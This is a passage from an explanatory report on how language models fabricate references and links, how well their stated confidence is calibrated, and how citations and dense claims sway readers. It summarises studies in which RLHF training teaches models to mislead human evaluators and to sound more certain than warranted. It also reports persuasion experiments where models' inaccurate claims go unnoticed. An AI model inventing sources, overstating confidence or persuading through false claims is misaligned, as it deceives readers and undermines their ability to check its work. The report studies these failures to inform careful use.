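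*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from a paper accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The paper cited Alex Brown and James Wilson, "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", in the *Journal of Software Engineering* for 2023. The entry looks normal, but Xu, Qiu and colleagues found no such article in the main databases. Sometimes a reference combines real details from different works. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that paired the exact title of a published study on fat tissue and the heart with the index number of a paper on orthodontics.

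A famous paper is much easier for a model to cite correctly than an obscure one. Its authors, title and journal appear together in thousands of documents, so once the model has written the first surname, the correct continuation is far more probable than any other. A paper that has been cited only twice influences the model much less, and the model can instead follow patterns common to references in the field. Models have the same problem with other facts that appear only once in their training data, so we would expect them to invent more references where the literature is thin, recent or little cited.

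Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four subjects and could not confirm 27 per cent of those on language technology and AI, 39 per cent in biomedicine, 42 per cent on climate and the environment, and 50 per cent in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to how research is published, since AI research appears mostly in free online papers, which are plentiful in training data, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Naser also cites a 2025 study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Xu and colleagues found a similar spread within computer science, from 29 per cent for language processing to 80 per cent for digital libraries.

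Models are also less reliable when citing recent work. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, 28 per cent of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, against 99 per cent of those dated to 2025. Some of that is unavoidable, since training data that ends in 2024 contains no papers from 2025. All ten models that Naser tested also did worse when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones. Naser reports rates of 74 and 55 per cent for this comparison, but both are well above the study's overall average of 42 per cent. That is impossible if all three figures cover the same references, so only the direction of the difference is safe to quote.

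The real references that a model supplies tend to be well known. In Naser's data, the typical real reference had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while 50 to 100 is normal for the fields concerned. Evaluations of a scheme in one city are often recent and little cited, so the councillor may get a classic study of New York when a lesser-known study of a town the size of their own would have been more helpful.

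Invented references also change from one attempt to the next, as one would expect if the model draws a new combination each time. Naser could match a title to a real work 29 per cent of the time when a model gave it in only one of three attempts, and 89 per cent of the time when it came up at least twice. Titles that three or more different models supplied were real 96 per cent of the time. Repeating a question is therefore a simple way to filter references, but it favours famous papers and could easily exclude a genuine evaluation of one city's rent cap.

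### Rates without web search

In a 2023 study that Naser uses as a baseline, Walters and Wilder found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were fabricated. Audits in 2026 covered many more models, and their results vary too much for a single rate to describe language models in general.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. Software searched for the titles of about 332,000 references and marked half as invalid because they had no match. The share marked invalid was 14 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4, 51 for GPT-5, 59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95 for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and agreed with the software on 392. But the software compared only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors counted as valid.

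These models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so the newest is more than a year old. The task was also hard. If a model can correctly cite only twelve papers in a narrow field but has to list thirty, it must either stop short or invent eighteen. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use. Turning on web search together with step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference in their tests. That is surprising given the HalluHard results, and it may not hold for products built around search.

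In Naser's audit, ten models produced 69,557 references, and the share that Naser could not confirm ranged from 11 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 57 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two features of the audit make these figures less alarming. Most of the models were small and cheap, and Naser deliberately left out the largest ones. The matching rule was also strict. More than half of the unconfirmed references narrowly missed the threshold, and when Naser had another model look up 75 of these near matches on the web, 71 turned out to be genuine, so many of the "hallucinated" references were evidently real works with garbled details. Under a looser rule, the range falls to between 9 and 24 per cent.

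Naser also concludes that models invent references only because people ask for them, since none of the 3,030 answers in a control group contained any. But that group's instructions told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result shows that models can follow an instruction, but not what they do when nobody mentions references.

The audit by Topaz and colleagues is the most recent and the most careful about what counts as an error. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without web search. Across all models, 55 per cent of the answers named a paper that does not appear in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35 per cent.

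Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10 per cent, but it declined to answer 52 per cent of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21 per cent were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined, fabricated 13 per cent. The same trade-off between guessing and abstaining complicates the scores on AA-Omniscience. On both tests, the share of definite answers that are wrong is the more useful number for a reader.

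The passages may have been unusually difficult. In an earlier audit, Topaz and colleagues had found that 50 of the 69 carried a fabricated reference in print, and some of those sentences may have no obvious real paper to cite. The models' titles bore little resemblance to the printed ones, so the models were inventing new papers rather than repeating fabrications already in circulation.

### Real works with the wrong details

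Topaz and colleagues also found that, among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was correct 97 per cent of the time and the year 96 per cent, but the list of authors only 52 per cent. Usually the model named the first author correctly and made up the others.

| Model | Real paper with working identifier (% of answers) | Authors correct (% of those papers) | Every detail correct (% of answers) |
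|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 28.7 | 19.9 |

These three models would rank equally on a test that checked only whether the cited papers exist. No model in the study got every detail right in more than 54.6 per cent of its answers.

Models still make these errors when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and asked for a complete entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. This is an easier task, since the paper exists and the model has been told which one to find. The models got 84 per cent of the individual details right, but only 51 per cent of entries were entirely correct.

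The 51 per cent figure makes the models look worse than they are. About three-fifths of the errors were missing details, and a missing issue number doesn't mislead readers. Only 1.8 per cent of the details had no traceable source, and another 1.0 per cent came from a different work. Some of these named a related journal, such as *JCO Oncology Practice* instead of the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*.

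Accuracy also depended on the paper, which is more worrying for policy work. The models got 93 per cent of details right for highly cited papers, 82 per cent for little-cited ones and 65 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. They searched in nearly every case, so the three figures should have been close together if search had made up for gaps in memory. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that models still rely heavily on memory. The gap was much smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 83 per cent on the recent papers against 57 for GPT-5 and 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the weakness is not common to all search tools.

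### Links from systems that search the web

Chatbots with search usually cite web addresses, which are easier to test than bibliographic entries. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested such addresses on a large scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Web pages often disappear, so a dead link is weak evidence that the address was invented, and they had to separate addresses that had expired from those that had never existed.

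Rao and colleagues used software that requested each address and counted it as dead if the site did not respond or returned any error other than "forbidden", which working sites often send to automated visitors. The software then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive held a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link was classed as expired. If it held none, the address was classed as hallucinated.

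The method can overcount or undercount invented addresses. The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved looks invented. An invented address can also pass as live if the website redirects unknown addresses to its home page. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they excluded blocked pages. But they also acknowledge that gaps in the archive inflate the count of invented addresses, so it seems fairer to treat the rates as estimates.

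They applied this to answers that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave to 100 research questions on subjects such as finance, science and technology. Two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. The other eight answered after a single query with search. In the table, links per question is each system's total divided by 100.

| System | Links per question | Invented (%) | Expired (%) |
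|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
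| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Between 3 and 13 per cent of the links were invented, although every system had access to the web. Expired links are reassuring, since a system that cites a page that used to exist probably found it in a slightly outdated search index. The four smaller OpenAI systems gave no expired links. The archive had no record of any of their dead links, which suggests that they were generating some addresses from memory. Their samples were small, though, and GPT-4.1's 5.4 per cent amounts to 18 links.

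ChatGPT sometimes cites web addresses that its search did not return. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 168,510 addresses cited in ChatGPT's answers, of which 159,580 had appeared in the search results. Users may have supplied some of the remaining 5 per cent themselves, so this figure is not a rate of invention.

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7 per cent of their links, and the eight other systems 4.8 per cent. The higher figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that agents which work through many steps may blend the addresses of several pages into a new one, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not see inside either product. Two agents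 that differ this much are not enough to show that deep research is riskier as a method.

Readers might expect a heavily referenced answer to be a careful one. Rao and colleagues found no such pattern, and they think the relationship runs the other way if it exists at all. In a second test they put expert-written questions from 32 fields to three models with web search. GPT-5.1 returned 46 links per question, of which 8.5 per cent were dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 11, of which 4.2 per cent were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came between them on quantity, with 28, but had the highest dead rate at 9.4 per cent. (Some of these may be pages that the search returned and the answer never cited, because Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the search tools' records.)

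The table only partly supports the idea that more links are worse. Apart from Google's deep research agent, the systems that gave six or more links per question invented 3.0 to 4.8 per cent of them, while those that gave three or four invented 5.4 to 8.8 per cent. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to their quality in either direction, although a longer list does give the reader more links to check.

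### The odds for a single report

A rate of 3.5 per cent sounds low, but a reader receives a whole report and not a single link. OpenAI's deep research agent gave about 41 links per question. If each has a 3.5 per cent chance of being invented, and the chances are independent of one another, the probability that all 41 are real is 0.965 multiplied by itself 41 times, or about 0.23. The probability of at least one invented link is therefore

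1 − 0.965⁴¹ ≈ 0.77

or 77 per cent. The statistical margin around the 3.5 per cent (3.0 to 4.1) moves this to anywhere between 71 and 82 per cent. The expected number of invented links in such a report is 41 × 0.035, or about 1.4. With Google's agent, at 113 links and 13.3 per cent, the expected number is 15 and at least one is a near certainty.

The errors are probably not independent. An agent writing about an obscure subject has fewer real pages to find, so every link in its report is more likely to be invented. An agent that invents a section of a ministry's website may cite several pages from it. Once a false address is in the draft, later passages can repeat it, as happened with incorrect references in the longer conversations of HalluHard. Such clustering leaves the average at 1.4 invented links per report, but fewer reports contain any. If all the invented links fell in a quarter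 of the reports, each of those would contain nearly six on average, and the chance that a given report contained any would be about 25 per cent instead of 77.

Some indirect evidence counts against extreme clustering. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. The increase was spread thinly over many papers. On SSRN, an archive for research in the social sciences, law and the humanities, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 7.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2.0 points. But human authors had picked and edited those references, so the pattern in a raw report could be different. The 77 per cent is better used as a reason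 to check every report than as a forecast for any particular one.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

A working link to a real page can still be worthless as evidence. For example, a model may write a claim from memory and then attach a page on the same subject. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and co-authors in which a retrieval system produced up to 57 per cent of its citations this way. Such a citation supports the claim only if the page happens to contain the same information.

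Another cause is that the model never opens the page. Search tools return a short extract with each result, and a model can answer from these extracts alone. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models given identical search results answered between 3 and 76 per cent of questions without opening anything, depending on the model. When they relied on extracts, 6.4 per cent of citations were unfaithful to the source, compared with around 2 per cent when they had opened pages. On one set of questions, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current ones. Those are small numbers, but the difference is too large to be chance.

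The best-known study of actual products is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC carried out with public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists from 22 organisations asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions in 14 languages and judged 2,709 answers. They asked each assistant to use material from the journalist's own organisation where possible, so they were often judging claims about reporting they knew well.

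They found significant sourcing problems in 31 per cent of answers, more than for any other fault. These included claims that the cited source did not support, answers with no sources, and unverifiable statements about sources. Gemini had such problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent for both Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini's rate was high largely because it often named a broadcaster without linking to it, and 42 per cent of its answers had no direct links.

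AI assistants sometimes cite sources that do not support their answers. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave a detailed answer and cited two sources that did not contain many of the figures. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited report did not say this. In an answer about the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three, and one of the unused articles was about a mumps outbreak. Staff at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". The assistants also made up some links, including a few to the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that such links would make readers think it had deleted a story.

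The answers date from May and June 2025, so the rates for these four products are well out of date. The rates were already falling then. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant problem had dropped from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, which is a reason to seek confirmation from elsewhere, though it does not make their journalists wrong.

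Tests of deep research agents have produced mixed results. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent across systems in DRBench's own tests, while the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality on DRACO, a newer benchmark. DRBench supplied the 100 research questions. HalluHard's much higher failure rates come from deliberately difficult questions.

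The rates differ partly because *Retrieved but Not Read* gives a rate per citation and the broadcasters give a rate per answer. If 2.3 per cent of citations are unfaithful and each answer has ten citations, about one answer in five will contain at least one unfaithful citation, which is not far from the broadcasters' results for every assistant except Gemini. An answer with one bad citation out of ten is still mostly well sourced, but that doesn't help a reader who needs the claim attached to the bad citation.

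### What automatic checking repairs

Software could do much of this checking before a person sees the answer. Rao and colleagues built a small program, urlhealth, that requests an address, checks the Wayback Machine if the page is missing, and labels the link as live, expired, probably invented or unknown. They gave three models access to it while answering 435 questions, so that the models could test their own links and replace those that failed.

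An 83-line program cut the share of dead links from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reductions of between 6 and 79 times. It is therefore hard to argue that invented links are an unavoidable result of using language models.

The headline results need some qualification. A separate table in the same paper puts the share of probably invented links at 1.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 after checking, possibly because it includes links that the model proposed and later dropped. The program also could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclassified links from their earlier test in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. The model must also be good enough to act on the program's warnings. GPT-5-nano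 kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, in some cases through 14 rounds, and 7.5 per cent of its final links did not work. Even if only 0.6 per cent of links are dead, a report with 41 links has a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

Software can also correct bibliographic details. Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their entries against records fetched from publishers and libraries, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 51 to 78 per cent. The revision made a correct detail wrong in only 0.8 per cent of cases. The gain was larger when the model searched and revised in separate steps than when it did both at once.

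Asking a language model whether a reference is real works much less well. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, with web search turned on. The average score was 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The most accurate model reached 56 per cent by labelling nearly every reference invalid.

Programs that look up titles in databases have the opposite weakness of flagging genuine works. *HALLMARK* (2026) mentions that ICLR, another large AI conference, ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false positives. Xu and colleagues reviewed 2,530 references that their own software had flagged in published papers and found that only 739 were invalid. Another 1,301 were real papers that the software had failed to match, and 490 were websites and other non-academic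 sources. Policy documents cite many government reports, consultancy studies and web pages, so a checker built for journal articles would probably raise even more false alarms there.

None of these tools can check whether a live page supports the claim, so a link checker would pass the article on mumps. Other programs compare a claim with its source. Rao and colleagues cite one, SemanticCite, that classifies support correctly 84 per cent of the time. That would help to decide which references to read first, but it is too low to replace reading them. Human review also misses many invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints with unmatched references into the journals that later published them, and estimated that 85 per cent of the invented references were still there.

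### The order in which to check a reference

Checking first whether the work exists saves time, because this is the quickest test. For a web page, this means opening the link. For an article or report, it means searching for the exact title in more than one index, and then on the publisher's site if the indexes have nothing. The Halvorsen and Pike reference would fail this test within a minute, because the journal doesn't exist either. Anyone who finds a dead link needs to check the Wayback Machine before calling it fabricated.

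If the work exists, the checker should next compare its details with those in the reference, including the full list of authors, since a correct first author proves little. The checker should also confirm that the identifier or link leads to the right work. A wrong page number is usually harmless, but a wrong author or year may mean that the model has merged two studies, and the claim could come from either or neither.

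The last and slowest test is whether the work supports the claim. The councillor would need to find the study's figure for rented homes and check whether it refers to the same kind of cap, the same period and the same measure of supply. The abstract or a search snippet is not enough, because a fall of 11 per cent in one group of buildings can easily become a citywide fall of 11 per cent in a summary.

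## How confident wording and citations affect readers

Suppose the councillor skips the checks and judges the answer about rented homes by how it reads. "Confidence" could then mean three things. Internal probability is what the model computed while writing, and it may have been only slightly higher for 11.4 per cent than for each of a dozen other figures. Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "90 per cent", if someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. Inferred confidence is how sure the councillor becomes after reading an answer with an exact figure, an even tone and a dated reference. Critics who complain about apparent confidence mostly mean inferred confidence, since chatbots don't usually show readers a probability.

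### Calibration in numbers

A model is well calibrated if it is right 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about housing. It states 90 per cent confidence in 60 of the answers and gets 48 of those right, which is 80 per cent. It states 60 per cent confidence in the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65 per cent. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

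calibration error = 0.6 × |90 − 80| + 0.4 × |60 − 65| = 8 points

The model's average confidence is 78 per cent and its accuracy is 74 per cent, so it is overconfident by only 4 points overall. The errors in the two groups are in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

To decide which answers to look up, the councillor needs a model with good discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Good calibration alone does not ensure this. A model that stated 74 per cent confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence would not help the councillor choose which to check. Researchers measure discrimination by pairing right and wrong answers at random and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. Tossing a coin would score 50 per cent. The model in the example scores about 59, counting ties as half.

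### Stated confidence in recent models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, but they got 79 per cent of the questions right. They were overconfident on harder questions, such as logic problems from the American law school entrance test, where they got 59 per cent right, and underconfident on easier science questions.

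In another test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, and estimated the probability that the guess was within a given margin. For a margin of one year, they gave an average of 34 per cent when the true probability was about 10 per cent. People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence doesn't fall enough as questions get harder. If so, a model's stated confidence is least reliable for obscure local figures, where the councillor most needs it.

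On the age test, confidence matched scores much more closely in models that reason before answering. Their average confidence was 53.5 per cent and their score was 54.2, compared with 66.5 and 52.8 for ordinary chat models.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25 per cent each time.

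That comparison can make a model look worse calibrated than it is, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that always stated 70 per cent and was right 70 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.21, worse than the guesser. Still, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is too high for accuracy alone to explain, and the researchers found it severely overconfident on two of the four question types. One volunteer is also weak evidence for any claim about people in general.

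A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for best on ConfidenceBench but was overconfident on a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where its stated confidence averaged 97.8 per cent and its accuracy was 84.3 per cent. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on the quiz, with stated confidence of 89.3 per cent and accuracy of 97.1 per cent.

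The newest figures come from an unusual task, guessing who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) counts how often models named the wrong person while stating at least 80 per cent confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so in 0.3 and 0.4 per cent of their answers, the two Gemini 4 models in just over 3 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5.1 per cent. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43 per cent, but its accuracy was only 5 per cent. The Claude models tended to understate their confidence. So not all language models still claim certainty regardless of what they know, at least when someone asks them for a number.

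*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares small models' stated confidence with the probabilities they computed for their answers, using exam questions with ten options. The models got between 16 and 29 per cent right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the computed probabilities.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Measures based on the models' internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. These models therefore compute useful information about their reliability that readers don't see.

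### Why human ratings can reward assured answers

Some of this confident wording probably comes from post-training. Developers can rate a language model's answers with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which ones people will prefer. If those people disliked hedging, training with the reward model can make the language model hedge less.

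*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against expressions of uncertainty. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and statements with hedges such as "I think" −1.86. Human raters also marked down doubt, but they did not favour emphatic certainty, choosing plain text slightly more often than emphatic text. Models trained on human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while versions without that training used more hedges than emphatic phrases. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested several reward models and found that all of them gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, to varying degrees.

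Training on approval can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared ordinary training on an imperfect reward with training that rewarded a model only for correct answers. Ordinary training produced a much larger rise in human approval and a larger rise in how often evaluators approved wrong answers. Rewarding correctness made the model more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this model's explanations were often unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure".

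These experiments are from 2024, and developers have changed their methods since. The latest Claude models are underconfident, which suggests that developers can resist the pressure to make models sound confident. Still, that pressure adds to the incentive to guess that most benchmarks create.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the difference between models' internal probabilities and the confidence people inferred from their answers. They recruited 301 people in the United States for experiments with three models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probabilities.

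When participants read the models' normal explanations, their estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, while the internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

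The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overtrust models in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of probabilities the models assigned to their answers, so the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten would trust these answers too much. The participants also mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, though councillors often do too.

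A further experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were more confident when the explanation began "I am somewhat sure" than "I am not sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, which is not a reliable difference. A model that writes three paragraphs about rented homes may therefore convince the councillor more than one that writes a sentence, without giving them better grounds for belief.

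### Citations that nobody opens

Citations should be more useful than tone, because readers can check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use them. Each of 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions on any topic and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations got relevant search results, while others got unrelated links from earlier participants' questions.

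Participants trusted answers with citations more than those without, even when the links were random, though less than when the links were relevant. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The software added the links after ChatGPT had written its answers, so the citations cannot have raised trust by improving the answers.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10 per cent. Even that is generous, since the researchers recorded a check when someone moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which is a long way from reading the page. (An obviously irrelevant address may be enough to expose a random link, but it would not expose a real housing study that says something else.)

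Answers whose citations people checked received lower trust ratings. This might mean that checking reduces trust, or that people check when they already have doubts, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. Their study design can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, people mostly took citations as a sign of reliability without checking them. Nearly all of these readers would miss the references, common in chatbot answers, that don't support the claims they are cited for.

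### Dense claims and political persuasion

Trusting an answer is different from changing one's mind about a policy. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), is the largest study of how language models change political views. It involved 76,977 British adults. The text conversations, each with one of 19 language models, covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

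The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions.

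Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to assess the accuracy of 466,769 of the claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The table shows the effect of four other changes.

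| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the replies that a reward model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

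The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive options would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

Models tend to become less accurate as they become more persuasive, but not always. Training on persuasive conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

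### Whether the false claims did the persuading

More persuasive conversations contained more false claims, but the falsehoods might be a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply, rather than what changed people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for this. Telling Llama to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, and conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.

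The fabrication test is weaker than it looks because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A change that small might not have measurably affected persuasion even if falsehoods were highly persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so a false claim seems to contribute about as much as a true one.

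Participants hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up." Both accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. These findings are correlational, and a better test would randomly assign participants true or false versions of the same claim.

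The 2026 study was designed mainly to compare models with skilled people. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, the models beat everyone they faced, including elite competitive debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 points. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than coached debaters.

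Confident wording did not explain the models' advantage over the human persuaders. The models used fewer emphatic phrases and fewer hedges, and adjusting for both did not reduce the advantage. This bears on step 2 of the critics' argument, which blames the confident tone. *New sources of inaccuracy* (Shao, 2025) had already noted that the tone's persuasive power was speculative and needed testing. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show that hedging lowers readers' confidence, but the number of claims seems to matter more in a long political conversation.

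The study shares its lead author and several others with the first, so it is not an independent replication. Evidence from elsewhere supports the basic effect, though not the role of false claims. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. In it, about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

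Other results limit what one can conclude for policy debate. The effects faded in both studies. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, participants contacted again after five to ten months retained 1.9 points of an original 12.9-point shift, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Changed attitudes also don't always lead to action. The 2026 paper cites earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The models in these experiments also had instructions to persuade, which the councillor's chatbot would not normally have.

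The models' advantage doesn't have to come with false claims, either. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. People who hear many claims from an accurate model in a debate might end up better informed than they would from reading campaign messages. But if listeners can't tell accurate models from inaccurate ones, they depend on whoever chose and instructed the model.

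### Expressed uncertainty, warnings and receipts

One remedy is to make a model's wording match its internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by taking the experiment that varied the wording and keeping only the responses where the two happened to match, so that "I am not sure" went with low probabilities and "I am sure" with high ones. For all three models, participants' estimates on these responses were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

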